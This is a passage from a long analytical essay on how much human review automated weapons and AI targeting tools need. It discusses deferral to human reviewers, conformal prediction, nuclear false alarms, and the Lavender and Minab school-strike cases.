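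Supporters reply that a person with seconds to decide will not foresee such a combination either. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading information that their own systems displayed correctly. After each accident, a commander can at least improve a written rule, for example by narrowing the permitted speeds or adding a corridor, and every ship will then apply the change the same way.

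This is a good reply where the choice is between a rule and a hurried guess, as it is for Phalanx. It is weaker in the Tornado case, where the inquiry found that the crew had time to wait. A rule can allow for this by letting the weapon fire automatically only when a track is a few seconds away, and referring a track that is a minute away to a person. Uniform rules also carry a risk, because one badly drawn condition will endanger friendly aircraft near every ship that uses it.

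### Supervisors with little to do

A person who watches a machine work correctly for weeks tends to stop following what it is doing. When it makes a mistake, that person has to work out what is happening and then decide whether to intervene, and may have only seconds to do both. After the 2003 losses, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school worried about operators' lack of vigilance and uncritical trust in automation, and asked Hawley to investigate.

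Forces can reduce the problem by keeping shifts short, inserting simulated false tracks and having supervisors assess some tracks themselves before they see the software's answer. They can also leave automatic mode off until there is warning of an attack. If a ship turns it on for 20 minutes, its supervisors have to pay close attention for 20 minutes, which is realistic. A base under threat of rocket fire may have to leave its guns on for months. The base-defence gunner had a much harder job, having watched the sky for that long before the first alarm.

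Even an alert supervisor cannot stop every bad shot, because nobody can review an active protection system's decision in a third of a second. Supervising that weapon means checking beforehand that the sensors work and friendly soldiers are clear, and turning it off if conditions change. This gives the supervisor control over whether the system is on, which supporters can defend as real control over the weapon, but it offers no protection against a fault that first appears when the system fires.

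### Missiles in their boost phase

Boost-phase defence tries to destroy a ballistic missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release warheads and decoys. A large solid-fuelled missile burns for about three minutes and a liquid-fuelled one for four or five. Within that time, satellites have to detect the launch and establish the missile's course, and the interceptor has to reach the missile.

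The table shows the effect of a 30-second delay for human approval. It assumes an interceptor that averages 4 km/s and must hit 15 seconds before the engines stop.

| | Solid fuel | Liquid fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Engine burn | 180 s | 270 s |
| Less detection and tracking | 45 s | 65 s |
| Less the safety margin | 15 s | 15 s |
| Left for approval and flight | 120 s | 190 s |
| Interceptor's reach with no approval time | 480 km | 760 km |
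| Reach after a 30-second approval | 360 km | 640 km |

The number of orbiting interceptors needed rises roughly with the inverse square of their reach, because an interceptor with a shorter reach covers a smaller area. Waiting 30 seconds for approval would therefore require about 1.8 times as many interceptors against solid-fuelled missiles and 1.4 times as many against liquid-fuelled ones. The totals are already very large. In a 2025 report on missile defence, the American Physical Society estimated that countering a rapid salvo of ten North Korean solid-fuelled missiles would take about 16,000 orbiting interceptors. An interceptor on the ground or at sea, 400 km from the missile's path, could reach the missile without the 30-second delay but not with it.

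Approval is therefore possible in principle, but each second it takes reduces coverage, and a defence with few interceptors may have no time for it. A president could instead authorise automatic fire in advance during a crisis, perhaps only against launches from known North Korean missile sites. The system could then shoot down a space rocket or a test missile, which can look much like an attack in its first minute, and doing so could start a war.

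Such a weapon would protect a whole country rather than a base or a crewed ship, so the 2023 directive's exemption for close defence would not cover it. If it could choose and attack targets without an operator's approval, it would need the full senior review or a waiver.

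## The case for sending only uncertain cases to people

If a machine gets nine cases in ten right, a reviewer who gives each case equal time will spend most of the day confirming correct answers. Supporters of selective review want the machine to settle the easy cases and defer the others to a person. The reviewer can then get to each deferred case sooner and spend longer on it.

A commander can defer only uncertain cases to people without letting a machine attack on its own. A person can still approve every attack, while deferral determines only which targets get a full examination first. But examination takes time, so deferral is little help to a crew with seven seconds to decide. It is better suited to searching imagery and long lists of possible targets, where there are far more cases than people to review them.

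### Selective classification

A selective classifier answers when its confidence is above a chosen level and otherwise abstains. The best rule for abstaining comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) describes such a system by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, which is the average loss on those answers. If every error counts the same, selective risk is the error rate. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every choice of confidence level.

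Suppose software labels 1,000 vehicles. It is 99 percent confident in 600 labels, 95 percent in 200, 80 percent in 120 and 60 percent in 80. If it is well calibrated, 72 labels are wrong.

| Confidence needed to answer | Share answered | Error rate on those answers | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 1% | 400 |
| 95% | 80% | 2% | 200 |
| 80% | 92% | 4.3% | 80 |
| None | 100% | 7.2% | 0 |

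The 200 labels with the lowest confidence contain 56 of the 72 errors, while 200 labels picked at random would contain about 14. A reviewer who starts with these low-confidence labels sees nearly four times as many errors for the same effort.

In a study sponsored by the Air Force Research Laboratory, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) simulated a version of this approach with two thresholds. The machine rejects low-scoring cases, accepts high-scoring ones and sends the rest to a person. With people reviewing 20 percent of cases, the best thresholds gave an F1 score of about 0.93. (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect system scores 1.) Reviewing more cases improved the score by smaller and smaller amounts.

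Muric and Minton calculated an F1 above 0.985 with less than 3 percent of cases reviewed, using scores from their company's record-matching software. But they did not have the correct answers for those records, so they estimated the number of errors from the software's confidence. The result depends on how accurate that confidence is and assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

### Conformal prediction

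When confidence scores are unreliable, it is hard to know how much confidence to require. Conformal prediction sets a cut-off using past cases with known answers. The developer scores each past case by how badly its true label fitted the model's output, then sorts the *N* scores in ascending order. For an error rate of at most *ε*, the cut-off is the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. With 99 cases and a 5 percent error rate, this is the 95th score. For each new case, the system lists every label that scores at or below the cut-off.

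*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the method to set alerts with a chosen maximum miss rate. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) turns the lists into actions for travel-document photographs. If the list contains one label, the system accepts or rejects the photograph. If it contains both labels or neither, the person has to take another photograph. A targeting system could send those cases to a human reviewer instead.

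The guarantee in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) applies to all the lists together, not separately to the cases the machine settles. A list with both labels cannot be wrong, so all the errors are in the other lists. If 5 percent of lists omit the correct label and 60 percent contain both labels, the machine is wrong in one in eight of the remaining cases.

An overall error rate can hide failures on rare threats, just as an overall accuracy figure can. Setting a separate cut-off for each class prevents this, but holding the miss rate for hostile tracks to 5 percent then requires at least 19 past examples of them.

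*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that how a reviewer should best use a list of possible labels is not well defined. A crew that sees "missile, jet" cannot tell from the list whether the odds are even or twenty to one.

### Learning to defer

A machine's uncertainty is a good reason to ask a person only if the person is likely to do better. Learning to defer therefore models the reviewer's errors as well as the machine's. In the example of the 1,000 vehicles, reviewers might correctly label 90 percent of the 120 vehicles that the machine labeled with 80 percent confidence. They might correctly label only 55 percent of the 80 vehicles with the lowest machine confidence, because those images are too blurred for anyone to label reliably. Reviewing the first group would cut its errors from 24 to 12, but reviewing the second group would raise its errors from 32 to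 36.

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn commanders that some uncertainty cannot be reduced, such as whether a fair coin will land heads on the next toss. Looking again at the same blurred image may not help either, although a new image could resolve the uncertainty.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on the deferred cases. In their test, software predicted on which days a river would be too warm for salmon. The software was right about 93 percent of the time even on the days it deferred, so simulated reviewers who were right 90 percent of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7 to 91.3 percent. The deferral rate leaves out what happens to the deferred cases, so *READY or Not* (2026) rejects it as a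 sufficient measure of a system.

### When a review is worth the delay

Let *H*ₘ be the expected harm if the machine's answer stands, *H*ᵣ the expected harm after a review, and *w* the cost of the delay and of the reviewer's time. The machine should defer when

*H*ₘ − *H*ᵣ > *w*

Under this rule, a reviewer should sometimes check a more confident answer before a less confident one. Suppose again that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, and count a false positive as 1 unit of harm. If the machine dismisses a track with a 3 percent chance of being hostile, the expected harm is 0.6. If it recommends firing at a track with a 60 percent chance, the expected harm is 0.4. A reviewer who can correct either mistake equally well should start with the first track, even though the machine is 97 percent sure that track isn't hostile. The law may still require someone to check the second.

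When reviewers are scarce, they should take the cases where each minute prevents the most harm. Six one-minute reviews that each prevent 2 units of harm are better than one six-minute review that prevents 6 units.

The backlog matters too, because each deferral makes other cases wait. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, simulated a language model that could pass questions to a queue of experts, who finished about one case every three rounds. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. Under these penalties, deferral is worthwhile only if the model's chance of error is above 31 percent when the queue is empty, or above 65 percent when four cases are waiting, even if no more cases arrive. The simulated experts are always right, so with real reviewers the machine should defer even less.

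A deadline further reduces the value of review, because a check that finishes too late can't prevent a mistake. A reviewer who can handle 60 cases an hour and receives 50 will finish 57 percent of them within five minutes of arrival. If the machine sends the reviewer only 20 an hour, the share rises to 96 percent. The system also needs a default for cases that nobody reaches in time. For an optional attack, the default should be to hold fire, but a ship facing a missile may need to fire by default.

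### Screening in stages

A fast model can screen everything and pass on only what looks suspicious. A slower model or another sensor then checks those cases, and a person sees what remains. Suppose a drone searching for missile launchers takes 10,000 images an hour, and 10 of them show a launcher. All the figures in the table are assumptions.

| Stage | Time per case | Launchers kept | Harmless images kept | Images passed on per hour |
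|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model on the drone | 0.05 s | 98% | 5% | 509 |
| Larger model on the ground | 1 s | 95% | 10% | 59 |
| Radar look at the same place | 20 s | 95% | 10% | 14 |
| Human review | 90 s, after a 48 s wait | | | |

An image that passes every stage takes about 2 minutes 40 seconds, most of it for human review. One reviewer can do the work in 21 minutes of each hour. If all 509 images from the first stage went straight to people, at least 13 reviewers would have to work without a break. However, each stage misses some launchers, so 8.8 of the 10 reach a person instead of 9.8.

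Running the first model on the drone saves transmission time because the drone can send a cropped image instead of the full one. Over a 10-megabit-per-second link, a 20-megabyte image takes 16 seconds to send, while a crop one hundredth of the size takes 0.16 seconds. But the drone's limited power may restrict it to a small model, which usually makes more mistakes. If the larger model screened every image and kept only 1 percent of the harmless ones, the first stage's false alarms would fall from 500 an hour to 100, but at one second per image the larger model would need three processors.

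Early stopping is a compromise in which a network outputs an answer partway through its calculation if its confidence is already high. If 80 percent of images stop after 0.2 seconds and the rest take the full second, the average is 0.36 seconds. If stopping early raises the error rate on those images from 1 to 2 percent, the drone makes 80 more errors an hour. Early stopping lets a processor handle more images, but it does not help hard images meet a deadline because they still take the full second.

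### The West Point controller

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a paper hosted by the US Military Academy at West Point, proposes applying selective review to the whole targeting process. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, of the US Army War College, worry that software searching satellite images could produce thousands of possible targets within seconds and leave them waiting for an analyst. They propose a logic controller that decides how many steps a person must verify for each target.

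The controller uses the model's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. It rates each as low, moderate or high and has a rule for each of the nine combinations. Human involvement is greatest when both are low and least when both are high.

| Involvement | What people verify before the final decision |
|---|---|
| Maximum | The output of every step |
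| Moderate | The identification or the risk assessment, if either misses a strict threshold |
| Minimum | Nothing |

The steps include detecting the target, choosing a weapon and checking the risk to civilians and friendly forces. At every level, an officer makes the final decision to attack.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories, so small changes in confidence don't cause sudden jumps in the result. A confidence of 66 out of 100 counts as half moderate and half high, and a risk tolerance of 33 as half low and half moderate. Four rules therefore apply, each with a quarter of the weight. The controller averages their results on a scale from 0 for minimum human involvement to 1 for maximum. If the two inputs matter equally, the average is 0.5, which means moderate involvement.

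Lowrance and colleagues present this as a design for future experiments. The two-input controller does not use queue length or the reviewer's accuracy, both of which affect whether a check is worthwhile. It also treats risk tolerance as a general setting, so a tank near a hospital and a tank in a desert would get the same level of checking if the model's confidence were the same for both. The design allows for further inputs, and risk to civilians would be a good one to add first.

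The final decision could also become a bottleneck. Lowrance and colleagues would spread it among several officers and let busy units pass targets to others. But with minimum human involvement, the officer who decides is also the first person to examine the target, and needs enough time to do both.

Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues instead that doctrine should specify the points at which a person must intervene. Fixed points are easier to teach and inspect, and a commander under pressure cannot reduce them by changing a setting. A force could combine the two approaches, for example by always requiring a recent image of any building and letting the controller choose the other checks.

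### How people treat deferred cases

Simulations usually assume that people judge a deferred case as they would without the machine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician decided how to treat nine patients with severe breathing problems, the first three without AI. For the other six, some clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers the conditions on which the AI was wrong or deferred.

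| | No AI | AI's predictions shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed nearly all of the extra false positives but none of the extra false negatives. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had ticked a box confirming that a deferral was not an opinion. False negatives rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 among those who had, so practice may help. However, the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people.

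An air-defence crew that made the same mistake would let missiles through. Deferral could also have a worse effect in real use, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A fielded system would have to estimate which of its answers were wrong.

What reviewers see on the screen can affect how well they do. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task, in which people scored 60.4 percent when they knew that the model had deferred and 57.4 percent when they did not. They scored 57.8 percent when they saw the model's prediction and 60.2 percent when they did not. The differences are small, but they favour telling reviewers that the model has deferred while hiding its prediction.

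### Confident errors and unfamiliar data

A system that sends people only the cases it is unsure about will never send them its confident errors. Saketos and colleagues had two language models answer each medical exam question 20 times and used the agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent. A system that asked for human review only when the answers differed would therefore have let through many wrong answers.

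The problem gets worse on unfamiliar data. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues added simulated cloud to satellite images and tested 16 image models. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 percent, but the models were still confident enough to answer nearly every case. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that abstention became worse at separating easy cases from hard ones as the data differed more from the training set. One of its tests used cancer images from a different hospital system.

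Yu and colleagues applied their river software to ten other sites, where it was wrong on 34 to 83 percent of days. A rule based on its confidence deferred only 8 to 36 percent of them. They also tried a gate that defers any case unlike the training data, and it deferred every day at every site. The gate was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten sites, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had time for every case. In the drone example, such a gate would send people 10,000 images an hour, which would take 250 reviewers. It would still be useful as a warning to stop relying on the software until someone has tested it in the new setting.

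*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) suggests a narrower rule for radar images, which is to send an image to a person when the radar's downward angle is far from every angle in the training images, however confident the model is. A network that learned 40 types of civilian vehicle got 57 percent right on average when the angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and 26 percent when it differed by 45. The system has this angle for every image, so it can apply the rule to each one.

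The rule would also help when the training library is incomplete. When ten vehicle types had no training images within 45 degrees of the test angle but the other 30 did, the network mistook the missing types for one of those 30 in about 90 percent of cases. In the same way, a network could mistake a lorry for a launcher if the lorry were missing from a military library. A confidence rule might have caught some of these errors, but Shaya recorded only the network's labels, not its confidence in them.

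### Checks that share a flaw

A second model is a poor check on the first if both make the same mistakes. Shaya compared a network first trained on photographs with one first trained on radar images. When the vehicle was blacked out, they still named its type correctly 63 and 68 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing, because both had learned to recognise the background. In a separate test on new terrain, where the vehicle was visible but the background was misleading, they were right only 23 and 17 percent of the time. Shaya does not report how often both were wrong about the same image, but agreement between the two networks would be weak evidence that a label was correct.

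In the drone example, suppose that 1 percent of harmless images always fool both camera models. The radar would then receive about 140 false alarms an hour instead of 50. If the radar's errors are independent of the camera models' errors, it would pass on 14 an hour to a reviewer who can handle 40. But if the third stage were another camera model with the same flaw, the reviewer would receive about 113 images an hour.

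An independent sensor that only checks the first model's alerts cannot find what that model missed. Suppose a radar checks only the places flagged by a camera model, and a new camouflage net hides launchers from the camera model. The radar will not scan those places unless it also searches some areas on its own.

### Random audits and the reviewer's sense of normal

If people review only the cases the machine defers, nobody learns whether its other answers were right. Saketos and colleagues found that a system learning only from deferred cases can overestimate its accuracy on one group, stop deferring that group, and never correct the mistake. Random audits prevent this by sending people some of the cases the machine labeled with high confidence. If 2 percent of those labels are wrong, checking 150 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. An audit may come too late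 for the target being checked, but it can reveal a fault before the next one.

Audits can also help reviewers who see only difficult cases. In the drone example, 64 percent of the images that reach the reviewer show a launcher, compared with 0.1 percent of all images. People in the rare-event labelling experiments raised more false alarms when the cases they were looking for were common, so a reviewer used to this queue may approve too readily on a day with no launchers. Adding ten images an hour, picked at random from those the machines had dismissed and left unmarked, would lower the share showing a launcher to 37 percent. It would also raise the average delay from 2.3 to 3.7 minutes if the added images took as long to check as the others.

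The machines miss only about one launcher an hour among nearly 10,000 dismissed images, so the ten-image audit would find one about every five weeks. Lowrance and colleagues rely on analysts to find missed targets by spot-checking raw images, which would be slow for the same reason. Staff could measure the miss rate much faster by inserting images of known launchers, but only for the types and disguises they thought to include.

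## The case for creating more time to decide

Selective review gives limited review time to the cases that need it most. Other critics question the shortage of time itself, arguing that militaries create many of their own deadlines and that moving a deadline can be easier and safer than trying to make people think faster.

Only some deadlines can be extended. A ship's crew cannot slow down an incoming missile, but a planner can usually postpone bombing a building by a day. The deadline for responding to a nuclear warning depends partly on physics and partly on policy.

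### What sets each deadline

| Decision | What sets the deadline | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at an anti-ship missile | The missile's speed and the distance at which the ship detects it | A radar in the air, or a position further from the enemy's coast |
| Attacking a mobile launcher | The launcher's crew, who may drive away | A drone that keeps the launcher in view |
| Bombing a fixed building | The attacker's schedule | A later date |
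| Launching nuclear missiles before an attack destroys them | The attacking missiles' flight time, and a policy of launching before they land | Forces that can survive an attack, and a policy of waiting |

Even the ship can gain time to decide by using an aircraft's radar. At 9,000 m, the aircraft's radar horizon is about 390 km away, though the radar may not detect a small missile at that distance. If it detects the faster missile 150 km from the ship, the crew has about 130 seconds to decide instead of 7. This requires an aircraft overhead, a working data link, and an enemy that fires from at least 150 km away.

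Passive protection, such as armour, bunkers and spreading forces out, makes waiting less dangerous, though it doesn't give a crew more time. When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, a crew minimizes expected harm by firing at anything with more than about a 5 percent chance of being hostile. If protection cuts the harm from a hit by four fifths, a miss is only four times as bad, and the threshold rises to 20 percent. If soldiers are already in a bunker when the rocket alarm sounds, their gunners can take more care to avoid hitting helicopters.

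While a crew is still unsure whether an object is hostile, it can also begin with steps that it can undo, such as calling the pilot on an emergency frequency, turning the ship or jamming a suspected missile's radar. These steps do little harm if the object turns out to be friendly, so the crew can take them on weak evidence.

If an interceptor had a reliable self-destruct command, a crew could even fire first and decide during its flight whether to cancel the shot. A crew that fired at the faster missile as soon as it had confirmed the track would have about nine seconds to cancel, compared with seven to approve a shot. But the interceptor would hit unless the crew cancelled it, so a distracted crew could kill a friendly pilot. Steps short of firing carry risks too. In 1991, for example, chaff released as a defensive measure drew automatic gunfire from the USS Jarrett.

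### Ten minutes for a president

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its own missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands, so that the attack cannot destroy them in their silos. The table shows how little of the flight time this policy leaves for a decision. Apart from the flight times, the figures are rough assumptions.

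| | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 15 min |
| Less detecting and assessing the launch | 5 min | 5 min |
| Less reaching and briefing the president | 5 min | 5 min |
| Less sending the order and getting the missiles away | 10 min | 10 min |
| Left to decide | 10 min | None |

Published estimates tend to give the president about 10 minutes or less to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

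Decision time matters because warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening. *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), by Congress's auditors, examined two American cases. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes the best-known Soviet case.

| Date | False report | Cause | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack, on American command posts' screens | Data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system | The satellites and radars themselves showed no missiles |
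| June 3, 1980 | Changing numbers of attacking missiles | A faulty computer chip put 2s where the count should have read 0 | The numbers made no sense, the command posts' screens disagreed, and the sensors showed nothing |
| September 26, 1983 | Five American missiles, reported by Soviet satellites | Sunlight reflecting off high clouds | The duty officer doubted that an attack would begin with five missiles, and ground radars did not confirm any |

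In 1979 the Air Force sent up fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines. Commanders could reverse all of these steps within minutes, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Even reversible steps can be dangerous in a nuclear crisis, because the other side may see bombers preparing to fly and conclude that an attack is coming.

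The Soviet duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to report the warning to his superiors, not decide whether to launch. He told them it was a malfunction, though he later said he had not been sure. He distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radars had detected nothing, but at first this was weak evidence of a false alarm, because real missiles would still have been below the horizon. It became much stronger evidence after a few more minutes without a detection.

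The main reason to wait for a second source is that real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose serious false alarms happen once every ten years and real attacks once every 500. About 2 percent of alarms are then real. If a second type of sensor confirms 95 percent of real attacks and one in 1,000 false alarms, its confirmation raises the probability of a real attack to 95 percent. If a shared fault makes the second sensor confirm one in ten false alarms, the probability rises only to about 16 percent. These rates are guesses, but they show why a president would want to know whether two warnings came through the same computer.

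### AI in nuclear warning

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to give leaders more time. Software could compare satellite, radar and intelligence reports within seconds. It might also detect preparations for an attack, such as missile trucks leaving their garages, hours before a launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 for using AI to process such data faster while leaving decisions to people. Better information could also calm a crisis if it showed that the other side was not preparing to attack.

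Faster processing alone would add only a few minutes. If AI cut the five minutes for detecting and assessing a launch to two, the president would have 13 minutes to decide instead of 10. Detecting preparations for a launch could add much more time, but the warning would be less certain because armies also move missile trucks for exercises and to protect them.

Critics worry that leaders would trust the software too much. No one has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers must train and test a warning model on simulated ones. If the model assigns a warning 97 percent confidence, nobody can check whether 97 in 100 such warnings are real. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), from the research organisation RAND, also describes the danger that an adversary could deliberately mislead such a system.

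Whether AI gives officers more time to decide may depend on how the display is designed. People exposed the false alarms by noticing that sources disagreed or that the reported attack made no sense. Software that combines every source into one score could hide that disagreement, while a list of what each sensor reported and which sensors share equipment could help an officer find the inconsistency sooner.

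In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not give leaders more time to make those decisions. A president with 10 minutes, one alarming score and advisers urging a launch still has formal control but has little chance to find a mistake.

### Proposals to drop launch on warning

Abandoning launch on warning would give a president hours or days more to decide, far more than faster software could. The president could wait to see whether any warheads landed, and then find out who had fired them. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, went further and argued for scrapping land-based missiles. They sit in known places, so an attack could destroy them, and a president might feel pressed to launch them before they were hit. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so they could still retaliate.

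Opponents reply that an enemy might be more willing to attack if it expected American missiles to stay in their silos. A first strike could also kill the president or cut the links to the submarines before anyone could order a response. These are serious objections. A country that wants to wait needs protected communications and a clear line of succession as well as submarines. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon kept the ability to launch during an attack but said that the United States did not rely on it for a credible response.

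That position weakens the case for hurrying. If enough weapons would survive to deter an attack, launching early saves some missiles at the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The argument is harder to make for Russia, which relies more on land-based missiles. An American decision to wait would not give Russian leaders more time, but it would remove one way a false American alarm could lead to a launch.

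### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

The short checks that journalists reported from Gaza were not due to a missile's flight time. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news site, published an investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early part of the war. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. An earlier check of a sample, they said, had shown that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

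The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to independently verify that each target met the legal and military criteria. The two accounts conflict most directly on how officers used the output. The anonymous sources were describing their own work, and the military has not published records showing how long analysts spent on each target.

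If the 10 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake, though not everyone on the list was attacked. Working eight-hour days, 50 officers could check all 37,000 names in about half a day at 20 seconds each, or about 15 days at 10 minutes each. Some real fighters would have fought or disappeared during the longer review. But one source described constant pressure from superiors to bring more targets, which suggests that officers worked quickly more to meet that demand than to respond to any particular threat.

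Even with ten minutes, officers would have needed other evidence about who the target was and whether that person belonged to an armed group. Confirming again that the target was male would have achieved little.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during the school day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Early counts were higher, and accounts differ on whether two or three missiles struck the school.

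The building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The new school had blue and pink decoration on its walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a play area appears in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. A satellite image published by Amnesty International (2026) shows people in front of the walled-off school on December 1, 2025, three months before the attack.

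The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the military's main target database, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, reportedly set the coordinates from that entry without checking that it was current. The military had several earlier chances to find the mistake.

| When | What could have corrected the entry | What happened |
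|---|---|---|
| From 2016 | Images of the new fence, entrances and sports field | The DIA kept the military label |
| 2019 | An analyst recorded changes at the site | The note stayed in a tool that had no link to the target database |
| On several occasions | Staff reviewed the building | Nobody updated the database |
| Before the war | An optional check of the intelligence, called target vetting | It is unclear whether Central Command asked for one |
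| In the last 24 to 48 hours | A final human review of planned targets | The building stayed on the list |

A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, reported the note and the optional check. It also found that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) had already examined the technical and operational risks to MARS.

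A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

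The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. Those specialists might have asked what else stood near the base. An inspector general found that the military no longer had the people, tools or infrastructure to comply with two federal laws on civilian harm. Larry Lewis, who advised the government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

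### The dispute over AI's part

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, so many people suspected that AI had chosen the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a different explanation from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the base was a "deliberate target", the kind planners select in advance from lists built up over decades. By their account, analysts either missed the changes in satellite images and the public information about the school, or failed to add this information to the database.

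Officials had said much the same in March. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites their view in The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on "human error in wartime."

In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review that gave the software a larger role. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the review found that old intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on Palantir's AI system had all contributed. The headline goes further than these reported findings, which do not identify the AI system as the sole or main cause.

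Both explanations can be right. People let the database go out of date, and others may then have trusted it more because it appeared in a modern system alongside current data. Just Security warns that software could have given an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence" even if the software didn't create the classification. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, holds the institution responsible and discusses Minab alongside the Kunduz hospital and Kabul strikes.

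Accounts still conflict on how the school got onto the target list. Klare writes that planners added it to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Albergotti's sources say that people had probably put the base on a target list long before. If Klare is right, a person should have checked the software's proposal before anyone approved it. If Albergotti's sources are right, the main failure was years of poor record-keeping, and the software at most failed to flag the target. Maven's logs could probably show which account is right, but the Pentagon has not published them.

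### The unreleased investigation

Egypt Independent, citing members of Congress, reports that an outside general submitted a first version of the investigation in April and that Central Command has held it since. An official quoted by KEYT attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported renewed pressure from Congress.

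In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the November 3 midterm elections, according to Crust News' sharply critical *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released the findings by November 26.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and another city, Lamerd, according to The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission called the school "clearly identifiable". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible, and Central Command denied responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

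Just Security's earlier legal analysis took a narrower view of Minab. It considered the failure to verify the target unlawful, but thought a mistake based on old data would probably not be a war crime without evidence of intent. It suggested dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, as a more realistic charge.

### Changes to Maven

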